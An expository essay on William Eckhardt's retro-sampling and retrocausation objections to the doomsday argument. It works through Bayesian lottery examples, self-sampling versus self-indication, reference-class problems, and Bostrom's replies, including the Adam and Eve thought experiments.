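# William Eckhardt's retro-sampling and retrocausation objections to the doomsday argument

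## The doomsday argument and the step that Eckhardt disputes

According to the doomsday argument, a person's birth rank, meaning their place in the order of all human births, raises the probability that humanity will die out early. Someone alive today has a rank of about 60 billion, the figure used in most of this literature. That rank will turn out to be extraordinarily low if humanity survives for millions of years and spreads through the galaxy, but unremarkable if humanity dies out within a few centuries. Defenders of the argument count this difference as evidence for the shorter future.

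The astrophysicist Brandon Carter came up with the doomsday argument but did not publish it. According to Bostrom (2002), in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, the first clear statement in print came in 1989 from the philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of the idea through the physicist Frank Tipler. Because Carter left no text on the argument, *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* reconstructs it by analogy with his other arguments about what observers can infer from their own existence. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published an independent version, which treats the present as a random moment in the lifetime of the species. It gives a 95% probability that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, according to *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

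Most people who encounter the argument think something must be wrong with it, while a small minority think it is obviously right. Bostrom counts several well-known philosophers and physicists in that minority. He thinks the argument fails, but not for the reasons most of its critics have offered.

William Eckhardt, a trader who left a doctorate in mathematics, was one of the early critics of the doomsday argument. He accepts the argument's mathematics but disputes one of the numbers that go into it.

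### Bayes' theorem and a lottery

A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability. A chance is the probability that a physical process will give a certain result. For example, a fair die has a chance of one sixth of landing on four. Credence and chance often have the same value, but they are different things. Once the die has landed under a cup, the physical process is over, but someone who has not looked should still have a credence of one sixth that it shows a four.

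The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability a person gives it before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior probability is the one they give it afterwards. To calculate the posterior using Bayes' theorem, they multiply the hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divide the result by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses.

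Eckhardt illustrates this with a lottery. It has either 10 tickets or 1,000, numbered from 1 upwards, and each size has a prior probability of one half. Someone draws a ticket at random, and it is number 7. In a lottery of 10 tickets, number 7 had a probability of 1/10 of coming up; in a lottery of 1,000, the probability was 1/1,000. So:

P(10 tickets, given number 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) = 100/101, or about 99%.

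Drawing ticket 7 raises the probability of the small lottery from 50% to 99%. Any other number from 1 to 10 would have done the same, because each ticket in a fair draw is equally probable. A number above 10 would have ruled out the small lottery, and the probability of that before the draw was 49.5%. The draw could easily have counted against the small lottery, which is part of why a number from 1 to 10 is such strong evidence for it.

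The same calculation can be done with odds. The prior odds between the small lottery and the large one are 1 to 1, and number 7 is a hundred times as probable in the small lottery, so the odds become 100 to 1. The odds shift more when the totals differ by a larger ratio. Bostrom imagines a man, Simpson, who flips a fair coin to choose between two urns, one with ten numbered balls and one with a million, and then draws ball number 7. Simpson should now be 99.999% sure that he has the urn with ten, but he still thinks the odds are fifty-fifty.

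Few people dispute any of this. The doomsday argument consists in doing the same thing with people.

### From tickets to people

Suppose that there are only two possibilities: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion. These are the totals that Bostrom uses, and they are a simplification that will need another look. Give each a prior of one half. The evidence is a birth rank of about 60 billion. If a person's rank is like a ticket from a fair lottery, then the probability of having exactly that rank is one divided by the total number of humans, whichever total is the true one. Therefore:

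P(200 billion, given the rank) = (1/2 × 1/200 billion) / (1/2 × 1/200 billion + 1/2 × 1/200 trillion) = 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

The rank does not appear on the right-hand side. As with ticket 7, it only has to be no larger than the smaller total. The figure of 60 billion is low by current standards. The Population Reference Bureau estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had been born. Using 117 billion instead of 60 billion still gives 1000/1001.

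The totals need to be chosen with more care. *Reasoning about doom* (Schwarz, 2024), a philosopher's notes on teaching the argument, runs the calculation with totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion and a rank of about 50 billion, and gets the same 99.9%. But by the Population Reference Bureau's count, more than 100 billion people have already been born, which rules out the smaller total. A new estimate of past births can therefore eliminate a hypothesis, but it cannot change how the argument divides the probability between those that remain.

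A lottery player can assign priors before the draw, but nobody starts out ignorant of when they live, assigns priors, and then discovers their birth rank. A person has to base their priors on everything else they know about the risks to humanity, setting their birth rank aside. Bostrom does not think this defeats the argument. Asking what a person would have believed in a state of ignorance can help reveal their current conditional probabilities, even if they were never in that state, although he warns against taking this as a general account of conditional belief.

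### How far the probability moves

The argument, if it works, supplies only the factor of 1,000 by which the odds move towards the smaller total. The resulting probability also depends on the prior, so a result of 99.9% does not show that humanity is almost certainly about to die out. With a prior of 5% for 200 billion humans, Bostrom's example, the posterior is about 98%. With a prior of one in 100,000, it is about 1%, which leaves a long future overwhelmingly probable. Leslie insisted on this point and argued that people who learn that the risk is higher than they had supposed have more reason to reduce it, for instance through nuclear disarmament or a system for detecting meteors on course for Earth. The essay *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, likewise treats the argument as an adjustment to the probability of doom, without a date.

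The date of human extinction depends on the birth rate as well as the total number of births. If 60 billion of 200 billion humans have been born, 140 billion are still to come. At a steady population of 12 billion, with lives of 80 years, 150 million people would be born each year, and the remaining births would take a little over 900 years. With the higher estimate of past births, fewer would remain, and they would take about 550 years. The same number of births could be spread over a far longer period if the population shrank a great deal or people lived much longer. Bostrom notes that humanity could then survive for millions of years even with a small total number of births.

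Schwarz also tries a wider range than two hypotheses, giving equal prior probability to every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ humans. After a person takes their birth rank into account, the probability of each remaining total is inversely proportional to its size. A total of 100 billion is then a thousand times as probable as a total of 100 trillion, as before. But there are far more large totals than small ones. A total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as a total within 500 of 100 trillion, which gives little reason for alarm.

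The update lowers the median total from 5 × 10⁹⁹ people to about 2 × 10⁵⁵. This is a huge shift towards doom, yet it leaves a person 99.7% sure of being in the first half of humanity. Much of that confidence comes from the implausibly high ceiling on the total. If the ceiling is lowered to 100 trillion and Schwarz's rank of 50 billion is kept, the probability that at least half of all humans have already been born rises from about 0.3% to about 9%. So the shift does not depend on having only two hypotheses, but how alarming the result is depends on the range of totals that someone takes seriously at the start.

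Schwarz also objects that people know much more than their birth rank. Suppose that a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days and now numbers 100 million. Anyone estimating how many bacteria the colony will ever contain would expect some more growth. The growth of the human population is similar evidence for larger totals, though people also know that such growth cannot go on for ever. Schwarz thinks it is very hard to say what all the evidence together supports.

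These are good reasons to distrust the number 99.9%, but they do not refute the argument, as an example from Schwarz shows. He imagines a device that will destroy all humans if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee their survival across the planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has yet measured that digit. There are essentially only two possibilities here, and a prior of one half for each seems right. Yet once we take an early birth rank into account, the argument implies that the digit is almost certainly even, without any measurement. That conclusion seems unreasonable, and if it is, the fault cannot lie in a careless choice of priors or too short a list of hypotheses.

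### The disputed input

Bayes' theorem needs the prior probability of each hypothesis and the probability of having one's birth rank if that hypothesis is true. The doomsday argument sets this second probability at one divided by the total number of humans. Once someone grants this step, the rest of the argument is arithmetic. Bostrom also identifies this step as the source of the surprising conclusion.

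In the lottery, the corresponding figure of 1/10 is a chance, because someone mixed the tickets and drew one by a physical process that made each ticket equally likely to come up. The London Review of Books essay observes that people built dice, roulette wheels and lotteries, the standard examples of randomness, to produce random outcomes. No one drew the people now alive at random from all the humans who will ever live, so a defender of the argument has to explain why a person should assign credences about their own rank as though someone had.

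Leslie answered that, without evidence to the contrary, people should think of their own position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". A person among the first 0.00001% of humans would be very untypical, but a person alive now would be fairly ordinary if the human race were about to end, because by Leslie's figures up to about 30% of all the humans born so far are alive now. Bostrom turned this into a more exact rule, the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, called their reference class. In the simplest version of the doomsday argument, the reference class contains every human, past and future.

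Eckhardt accepts Bayes' theorem but rejects this input. He does not need to propose his own probability for having a rank of 60 billion, because the shift depends only on the ratio between the probability of that rank under the smaller total and its probability under the larger. Leslie's reasoning makes this ratio 1,000. If it were 10, equal priors would give the smaller total a probability of 91%. If the rank were equally probable whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, the ratio would be 1, and a person's priors would not change, however low their rank. Eckhardt can therefore stop the argument by showing that nobody has justified the ratio of 1,000.

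Eckhardt has disputed the doomsday argument in three texts. "Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument" (*Mind*, 1993) challenges the premise that a birth rank is an equiprobable draw from all humans who ever live, which Eckhardt calls the human randomness assumption. *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday* (*Journal of Philosophy*, May 1997) extends the dispute to the shooting room, a dice game in which ever larger groups of people each face a roll at the same odds until one group is shot. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* describes the 1997 paper as a reworking of Leslie's puzzle. The short book *Paradoxes in Probability Theory*, which Springer published in September 2012 with a copyright date of 2013, discusses the doomsday argument alongside six other puzzles, including a version of the shooting room that uses bets instead of shootings. One of Eckhardt's objections to the human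 randomness assumption is that it would require the future to influence the present.

Eckhardt's book aims to resolve its paradoxes for good. On one of them, Newcomb's problem, he says he is looking for "an incontrovertible argument", then adds in brackets, "Of course it will be controverted." The mathematician Haggstrom reviewed the book for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He found it a pleasure to read and its solutions "mostly controvertible", as he reports in *Sju paradoxer* (Haggstrom 2013), a blog post that quotes the review.

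## Is a birth rank a random sample?

Under the human randomness assumption, a birth rank is like a ticket from a fair lottery. Eckhardt shows that the doomsday shift then follows for any number of hypotheses at once. Write P(i) for the prior probability that i humans will ever live, and r for a person's birth rank. If rank r has a probability of 1/i for every total i of at least r, Bayes' theorem gives:

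P(i, given r) = (P(i) × 1/i) / (the sum of P(j) × 1/j over every total j from r upwards).

A rank of r rules out totals below r, because nobody can have a rank higher than the number of people. The theorem multiplies each remaining prior by 1/i and rescales the results to add up to one. Whatever the priors were, this raises the probability of the smaller of any two remaining totals relative to the larger, so earlier doom always becomes more probable.

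If rank r instead has the same probability, c, for every total of at least r, then c cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem. Learning that a person's rank is r then rules out totals below r but doesn't change the relative odds of the others.

### Eckhardt's reasons for rejecting the draw

Leslie used stories about urns and lotteries to defend the assumption that a birth rank is a random sample. In one, which Sober recounts in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, a ball with your name on it is drawn seventh, which is evidence that the urn held twenty balls rather than a thousand. Eckhardt objects that such stories assume the random draw that is in question.

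Eckhardt also argues that nobody can be a random sample from both humans and mammals. A random draw from all mammals would probably pick a nonhuman, such as a mouse, which a random draw from humans could never do. The choice of group greatly affects the doomsday argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a quadrillion other mammals will ever live, whatever happens to humanity. A random mammal then has a 1 in 1.0002 quadrillion probability of being the 60 billionth human if there will be 200 billion humans, and 1 in 1.2 quadrillion if there will be 200 trillion. The first probability is about 1.2 times the second, compared with 1,000 times for a draw from humans alone. With even priors, the probability of the smaller total therefore rises from 50% to about 55%, instead of 99.9%.

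One reply is that mice cannot wonder about their birth rank, so they do not belong in the reference class. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, makes a similar point about a class of "oaks-or-humans", arguing that a person could not in any meaningful sense have turned out to be an oak. This excludes oaks, and perhaps mice, but Eckhardt's 1993 paper raises the harder case of future human brains inside robots. We have to decide whether these count as human before we can say what i is. It would be odd if that decision changed what a person alive today should infer from being the 60 billionth human.

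Eckhardt also objects that people single themselves out by thinking about the doomsday argument, which they can do only after somebody has invented it, and inventions do not occur at random times. Bostrom (2002), in the chapter *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, replies to a related worry that a Cro-Magnon who understood the concepts could have used the argument too. Bostrom grants that the Cro-Magnon would have been badly wrong, but if every human guessed that they were not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them would be right, whatever the total. That percentage applies to everyone who will ever live, however, and Eckhardt argues that the people who actually make the guess are not a fair selection from that group.

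### The same probability for every total

Eckhardt's alternative has its own difficulty. Suppose that 200 billion humans will ever live and that each of their ranks has the same probability, c. If a person must have one of these ranks, the probabilities add up to one, so c is 1 in 200 billion. With the same c and 200 trillion humans, the probabilities would add up to 1,000. In general, the probabilities of i ranks add up to ic, which cannot equal one for two different values of i if c stays the same.

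Letting some ranks be more probable than others does not remove the problem. If each of the first 200 billion ranks has the same probability whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, the probabilities of those ranks sum to 1 in both cases. A person would then have to be certain that they are not one of the later humans, even if 200 trillion will live.

Someone can escape this by denying that a rank is a draw. A person who already knows that they are the 60 billionth human can give that rank a probability of one whichever total is true, so that it is not evidence for either total. This option is the closest to Eckhardt's own position. Alternatively, they can give each rank the same minute probability c under either total, and treat the remaining probability as the chance that they never exist. Their chance of existing is then c times the total number of humans, which is a thousand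 times as great with 200 trillion humans as with 200 billion. On this view, called the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is itself evidence for the larger total.

Self-indication cancels the doomsday shift exactly. If totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans start out equally likely, the fact that you exist raises the probability of 200 trillion to 1000/1001. A birth rank of 60 billion then favours 200 billion by a factor of 1,000, so the odds return to 1 to 1. Bostrom credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with the first, rather obscure, version of this objection in 1992. He credits Kopf and colleagues with showing in 1994 that the cancellation is exact.

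Bostrom illustrates the idea with 303 people asleep in four tall buildings. Three buildings hold 100 people each, one to a floor, and the fourth holds three people, one on each of its lowest floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. Someone who wakes up should be 99% sure of being in a full building, because 300 of the 303 sleepers were. If they then discover that they are on the second floor, their confidence should fall to 75%, which was the experimenter's chance of picking a full building. A doomsday-style calculation starts from 75%, gives no weight to waking up, and arrives at 8%. Anyone who bet at those odds would lose money over many repetitions.

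By Bostrom's account, Leslie seemed to accept the comparison with human history, provided that the experimenter runs the experiment only once. Leslie agreed that over many repetitions the odds would approach Bostrom's. Bostrom explains this condition with a coin that God tosses, creating ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. After many tosses there would be both large and small groups of actual people, and a person would more probably belong to a large one. After a single toss only one group exists, and merely possible people cannot find themselves in any situation. So on Leslie's view, people who find themselves alive after a single toss learn nothing about the coin from it. Bostrom came to agree that self-indication is wrong, and his best-known reason is the case of the presumptuous philosopher.

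Bostrom imagines physicists in 2100 who have narrowed the theories of everything down to two. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physical evidence favours neither, but a simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts self-indication tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because their own existence already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as probable. The doomsday argument cannot cancel this shift, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. Bostrom adds that self-indication would also make a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, if they initially gave that hypothesis any nonzero probability.

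Monton tried to build a doomsday argument that needs no knowledge of birth rank, which would have provided the missing cancellation. Bradley (2005) argues in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* that the attempt fails.

Recent astronomy papers run into the same problem. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) examine a rule Radford Neal proposed in 2006, that a person should take into account only that someone with exactly their memories exists somewhere. Applied to birth ranks, the rule works like Eckhardt's constant c and only rules out totals that are too small. But when they apply it to life in the universe, using a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, it makes a person 99.9% sure, merely because they exist, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*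 (2026) points to a conflict between observation and self-indication, which favours a crowded universe. Astronomers have so far found no other civilisations, although they have searched only a small part of the sky.

Eckhardt can avoid these problems by holding that a birth rank is not a random draw. He must then account for people who do not know their rank, and his opponents pressed him on this point.

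### Reasoning without knowing one's rank

Leslie imagined an experimenter who gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. Each recipient knows the plan but not which century it is. If every recipient bets on the later century, 5,000 of them win and three lose, so each should be more than 99.9% confident of living in the later one. The recipients are not all alive at the same time, but this does not seem to undermine the reasoning.

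Eckhardt complained that this answers an objection he never made, since he had not claimed that people from different centuries can never belong to the same reference class. The emeralds case also differs from the doomsday argument in two important ways. First, the plan fixes the numbers at three and 5,000, so nobody has to compare a small total with a large one. Second, the recipients do not know the date.

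Another thought experiment that Leslie discusses, the amnesia chamber, comes closer. A person in an isolation chamber has forgotten their birth rank and is deciding whether there will be few humans or many in total. Learning that their rank was higher than the smaller total would prove that there will be many. So learning instead that it is low enough to fit both totals must count in favour of few. Otherwise, learning their rank could only ever raise their confidence in many, and they should have raised it already. Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, argues that a person who leaves the chamber has the same evidence as everyone outside it, and it is hard to see why the order in which they received it should matter.

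The amnesia chamber makes it difficult to deny that learning a low rank favours the smaller total, but it does not settle what the person should have believed beforehand. Someone who accepts self-indication would at first have strongly favoured the larger total, so learning a low rank would return them to the ordinary odds.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have the required ignorance, which means having all the evidence about the risks to humanity that people actually have, but no clue to their own rank. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom tries to construct such a case with a million alien species, so that a person does not know their rank among all observers. He concludes that this fails because the person still knows they are about the 60 billionth human. They could reasonably give equal probability to every place their species might occupy among the million, without doing the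 same for every place within the species.

Bostrom's more general reply is that the doomsday argument does not require anyone to believe that people were really assigned to dates at random. The self-sampling assumption only fixes conditional credences. If a fraction p of a person's reference class has some property, they should have a credence of p that they have it, before taking into account whatever else they know. Brewer and colleagues make the same point with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant guesses which of three doors hides a prize. The contestant can give each door a probability of one third without supposing that anyone placed the prize at random.

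This is a good answer to the complaint that no one drew people from an urn, but everyone alive today knows more about their birth rank than the contestant knows about where the prize is. Bostrom responds that learning about a random sample does not make it less random. A ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random sample after you have seen that it is number 7. That is true, but the example begins with a random draw, so it doesn't show whether a birth rank was ever a random sample. Bostrom accepts that the case for self-sampling has to rest on other grounds, and that the doomsday argument fails if the credences self-sampling recommends are unjustified.

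### Sowers, Sober and Franceschi

Eckhardt compared births to a machine that issues numbered tokens, one a minute, until it has issued either 50 or 100. The number on a token depends on how long the machine has been running. George Sowers developed this idea in 2002 with an example in which you take balls out of an urn one at a time to find out whether it contains ten or a million. If your boss comes back and asks for the answer when you have counted seven, you can say only that there are at least seven.

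Bostrom replies that the answer depends on when the boss comes back. If every count up to the number of balls in the urn were equally probable, a count of seven would strongly favour the urn with ten. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, describes a device that works this way by picking a ball at random, then releasing balls in order until it reaches that number. So a rank can depend on time and still be random. But if the boss was always going to return after seven balls, a count of seven is certain with either urn and favours neither. No known process ties the date of a person's birth to the number of people born afterwards. In terms of chance, births therefore look more like Sowers's urn than Franceschi's device, and Bostrom has to rely on credence instead. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007) finds that Sowers's example reduces to the same probability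 model as an earlier one by Dieks, so it may add less to the debate than it appears to.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, accepts urns as models of chance processes. If an arrow hits someone on an island, they can ask whether the archer was aiming at them or shooting at random, because the archer had some propensity to do one or the other. But Sober finds nothing that could have a propensity to assign people to dates.

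Sober also proposes a test. If people were random samples, then among equally old organisations that still exist, the ones someone joined early in life should tend to collapse sooner than the ones they joined later. Sober joined a coin-collecting association as a child and a philosophical association as an adult, and sees no reason to expect the coin-collecting one to collapse first.

The test does not work, however, because even random joining dates would not help predict which organisation will collapse first. Suppose that someone did join each organisation at a random point in its whole life. Given that they have already joined and that both organisations still exist, each joining date is equally likely to fall anywhere between the founding and today, however long the organisation goes on to last. Sober's point about the missing mechanism does not depend on this test.

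Franceschi tries to accommodate both sides by comparing two urns. An ordinary urn contains either 10 or 1,000 balls from the start, while the other contains 10 balls when someone draws from it and may receive another 990 later. Drawing ball 5 is evidence for the smaller total in the ordinary urn but is no evidence either way in the other. Franceschi sees no objective way to decide which urn human history resembles, so as a first step he gives each a probability of one half. A person who starts with even odds on the two totals and draws ball 5 should then be about 66% sure of the smaller one, which is a weaker shift than Leslie's. The even split between the urns relies on a principle of indifference, which Sober rejects in this debate. It also would not persuade Eckhardt, who thinks the ordinary urn is the wrong model.

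### The choice of reference class

Leslie thought that people could choose the reference class more or less as they liked, as long as they adjusted their priors to suit. Someone who wants to know how many red balls an urn contains can decide whether to count the pink ones, and someone interested in the future of two-armed humans can leave out three-armed descendants.

Bostrom shows why this does not work. Suppose someone is convinced that as long as humans exist, they will know who discovered the structure of DNA. This person also gives a 25% probability to human extinction before 2100. Their reference class could be all humans or only those who know about Crick and Watson. The prior is 25% in both cases, but the two classes lead to different posterior probabilities of extinction before 2100.

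Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class is only an apparent problem, so long as the class is large enough for the question. They keep the factor of 1/i and interpret it as the fraction of *Homo sapiens* that a single person makes up. To sample from the whole genus *Homo* instead, one multiplies this by the fraction of the genus that belongs to *Homo sapiens*, and the same reasoning applies.

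The multiplication is correct, but it preserves the doomsday shift only if that second fraction does not depend on how many humans there will be. In the example with a quadrillion other mammals, humans make up about 0.02% of all mammals if 200 billion humans ever live, and about 17% if 200 trillion do. This difference cancels nearly all of the shift. So the choice of class can still matter, depending on what a person believes about its other members.

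Bostrom's own doubts about the doomsday argument start with whether a birth rank is a random sample. He imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands tails or a hundred if it lands heads, each in a numbered cell. They spend the morning not knowing their cell numbers and learn them in the afternoon. If a person in cell 7 follows the doomsday argument and reasons as a random member of everyone the machine created, the probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 10/11.

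But a person might instead reason as if their current moment were a random sample from the moments in people's lives, and they then have to decide which moments to include. Morning moments differ from afternoon ones because nobody knows their cell in the morning. Bostrom thinks it is reasonable to put afternoon moments in cells 1 to 10 into a class of their own. One tenth of the moments in this class belong to cell 7 however the coin landed, so the number 7 is no evidence about the coin and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. This doesn't break the rules of Bayesian updating, because a person who learns their cell number also loses the information that they are currently ignorant of it.

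Bostrom considers both answers rationally acceptable, and suspects that no generally accepted principle of rationality singles out one reference class as correct. People alive now and people in the distant future differ in what they know at least as much as the morning and afternoon prisoners do, so a person may put the two groups in separate reference classes and leave the priors unchanged. He therefore finds the doomsday argument inconclusive.

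Bostrom does not abandon self-sampling, which has other uses, such as working out what observers should expect to see if a given cosmological model is true (*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*). He and Eckhardt agree that nobody has to accept the ratio of 1,000, but Eckhardt thinks accepting it is a mistake, while Bostrom thinks it is permissible.

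## Does the argument need the future to influence the present?

One of Eckhardt's reasons for calling the ratio of 1,000 a mistake concerns time. In his 2013 book, Eckhardt argues that a birth rank could be a random draw from all humans only if later events influenced earlier ones. The objection has four steps:

1. The doomsday argument works only if the probability of a person's birth rank depends on how many humans will ever live.
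2. That number includes people who have not been born yet.
3. If a random draw gave a person their rank, the draw must already have given those unborn people their proper weight.
4. How many of them there will be depends on later events, so later events must have influenced the draw.

The third step describes retro-sampling, a supposed draw that gives weight to people who do not exist when it takes place. The fourth describes retrocausation, in which a later event influences an earlier one.

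Eckhardt gives the example of a catastrophe that people avert in 2050. If it had struck, the total number of humans would have been fairly small, but after it is averted, trillions more may be born. Under the human randomness assumption, the larger total makes it far less probable that someone born in 1990 would have the birth rank they do. Averting the catastrophe in 2050 would then have affected the odds of a draw that took place sixty years earlier.

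His other illustration is a lottery in which someone adds higher-numbered tickets after the draw, much like Franceschi's urn, which may receive more balls. If a player draws number 7 from tickets 1 to 10, the probability of that draw was 1/10 whether or not the organisers add tickets 11 to 1,000 the next day, so the draw is no evidence about whether they will add more tickets.

### Dependence and influence

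The weak point in the objection is the move from dependence to influence. Eckhardt defines correlation as a lack of independence. Two events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and otherwise they are correlated. This definition does not mention time or causes, and it is symmetrical. If A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable by the same factor:

P(A, given B) / P(A) = P(B, given A) / P(B).

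A packed suitcase in a neighbour's hall on Monday evening is evidence that she will fly somewhere on Tuesday. People who fly on a Tuesday are also more likely than others to have had a packed suitcase the evening before. The probability of the suitcase depends on the later flight, but the flight did not cause the packing. Her plan to travel caused both, and she will still have packed if a strike grounds the plane.

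Inferring retrocausation from dependence requires ruling out a common cause. For birth ranks, this is not hard. Present conditions such as the size of nuclear arsenals affect how many people will be born, but a person's prior already accounts for them, and the doomsday shift is applied to that prior. Schwarz's device, which will either destroy humanity or protect it depending on a digit of a physical constant, leaves even less room for a common cause. The digit determines how long humanity lasts but doesn't affect the ranks of people born before the device acts.

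The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the principle that two correlated events have a common cause if neither causes the other. Anyone who accepts this principle and finds no common cause for a person's birth rank and the number of later births must either believe in retrocausation or, like Eckhardt, deny that the two are correlated.

### Credences about one's own position

Bostrom argues instead that the doomsday argument never needed a correlation between events in the world. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he names Eckhardt only in a footnote listing critics, but he answers the same type of objection from the physicist Ken Olum, who complained that theories like Bostrom's presuppose that regions of the universe with no causal connection to Earth affect what happens here. Bostrom replies that the probabilities in question are credences, or degrees of belief. Observers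 in a remote galaxy don't affect the chance of anything on Earth, and any such effect would violate special relativity, but a person's beliefs about those observers can still affect what they should believe about events nearby.

The reply also applies to people who are distant in time. Self-sampling is a rule for assigning credences, so it does not assume that a "time-travelling stochastic stork" delivered babies to random dates. Bostrom also applies the rule to people who are alive at the same time. If someone did not know whether Sweden or the United States had more people, he thinks learning that they were Swedish would give them some evidence that Sweden did. Nobody would object that the other Swedes must have caused this person to be Swedish.

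In his reply to Sowers, Bostrom adapts the example of the machine that creates ten or a hundred prisoners in numbered cells. The machine now tosses its coin and then creates the prisoners one at a time. Each lives for a single day and learns their cell number at noon. Before then, they cannot work it out from the date, because they do not know the date either. Bostrom thinks the prisoners should have the same credences as if they all existed at once, so a prisoner who follows the doomsday argument again becomes 10/11 confident of tails on learning that they are in cell 7. This does not require the prisoners of later days to have influenced anything.

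But the coin in this example has already landed, so the prisoner is drawing a conclusion about the past. Suppose instead that the machine creates the first ten prisoners and only then tosses the coin to decide whether to create ninety more. By the same reasoning, the prisoner in cell 7 should be 10/11 confident that a fair coin will land tails several days from now, which is much harder to accept.

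Bostrom discusses a case with this structure in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Joe, an amateur scientist, has discovered that he is the only observer the universe has contained so far. He builds a quantum device that will produce a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of one in ten. Unless it produces a zero, a second machine will create ten thousand clones of him. If it does produce a zero, he will be the only observer there ever is. Joe knows that he is the first observer, which is certain if he is the only one but has a probability of 1/10,001 if there will be clones. Therefore:

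P(zero, given that Joe is first) = (1/10 × 1) / (1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/10,001), or about 99.9%.

Joe knows that the chance of a zero is 10%, but he should be almost certain of getting one. This seems to violate the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which is roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event should have an equal credence in it. Lewis made an exception for people who have "inadmissible" information. Bostrom argues that Joe has some, because he knows his own place in the order of observers. Chances summarise objective facts about the world and leave out facts about who or when one is, so a person who knows such facts about themselves may have to hold a credence that differs from the chance.

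Bostrom's answer makes Joe's beliefs consistent, but it does not explain why Joe's place in history should be evidence about the device. The usual example of inadmissible information is a reliable crystal ball. An image in it would be evidence about a future event because the event had somehow produced the image. Joe, by contrast, was the first observer before he switched anything on. Eckhardt could therefore drop the talk of influence and ask why a fact that has no connection with the outcome should override a known chance of 10%.

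### What supports the rule

A defender of the doomsday argument must therefore treat self-sampling either as a physical process or as a rule for credences. Eckhardt is right that a physical process would need retrocausation to assign people to ranks at random with the right weight for everyone still to come. A rule for credences needs no retrocausation, but the defender can no longer justify it by pointing to a random process. Bostrom treats self-sampling as a rule for credences and offers two defences of it.

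The first relies on examples such as a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells that are blue on the outside and ten in cells that are red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of their cell should be 90% sure that it is blue, and if they all bet on blue, ninety will win. It does not matter how they came to be in their cells. But these prisoners, like the people in Leslie's emeralds case, do not know their own position. Bostrom acknowledges that if the rule applied only until a person discovered their position, it would be "fairly toothless" and would not support the doomsday argument.

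His second defence comes from cosmology. In a large enough universe, random processes will lead some observer to make each possible observation. Even a theory with the wrong value for the strength of gravity would then predict that some observers measure the value that physicists have measured. No measurement could count against the theory unless physicists asked what fraction of observers would get that result, which self-sampling lets them do. This is a good reason to want some rule like self-sampling, but it gives less support to the way the doomsday argument uses it. Cosmologists need a reference class that includes observers who measure other values, but it could leave out people who know that they live in a different period of human history.

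### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Even if self-sampling is only a rule for credences, a person who follows it may end up believing that their decisions affect events with which they have no causal connection. Bostrom explores this in three stories about Adam and Eve, the first two humans. They know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise no one else will ever exist.

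In the first story, a serpent tells Adam and Eve that they can have sex without worrying about pregnancy. Suppose that the prior probability of pregnancy is one half, and that ten billion people will live in total if Eve conceives. Her chance of being one of the first two people is then only 1 in 5 billion if she conceives, but it is 1 if there are no others. Her credence that she will conceive should therefore fall from one half to about 1 in 5 billion. In Bostrom's story, this holds even if she has all the medical statistics she could want.

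In the second story, Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, by a method that cannot fail, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The prior probability of such a deer is one in ten thousand. With the same ten billion people, the odds become about 500,000 to 1 in favor of its coming, so Adam need not go hunting. In the third story, Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and Eve then decides that they will have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can be almost certain that it is, although the order of the cards was settled before she decided.

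Bostrom argues that self-sampling does not imply that Adam can summon deer or that Eve can rearrange a pack of cards in the past, although they seem able to. Self-sampling gives Adam good reason to expect a deer, but he could still be wrong. An onlooker who knew the same facts but was outside Adam's reference class would still put the probability of a deer at one in ten thousand.

Bostrom uses a simplified version of Lewis's account of conditionals to decide what would have happened if Adam had tried his scheme. He considers a possible world where Adam forms the intention, but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the actual world in its laws and its history up to that moment. The deer in that world are wherever they would have been anyway, and no law of nature connects them with Adam's family plans. So almost certainly no deer would have come, and Adam would have found out that he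 had no special powers.

Adam cannot reach this conclusion himself, because he does not know, as people today do, that billions of humans came after him. If he knew that better-informed people would exist, he ought to adopt their credences, but he is unsure whether they will exist.

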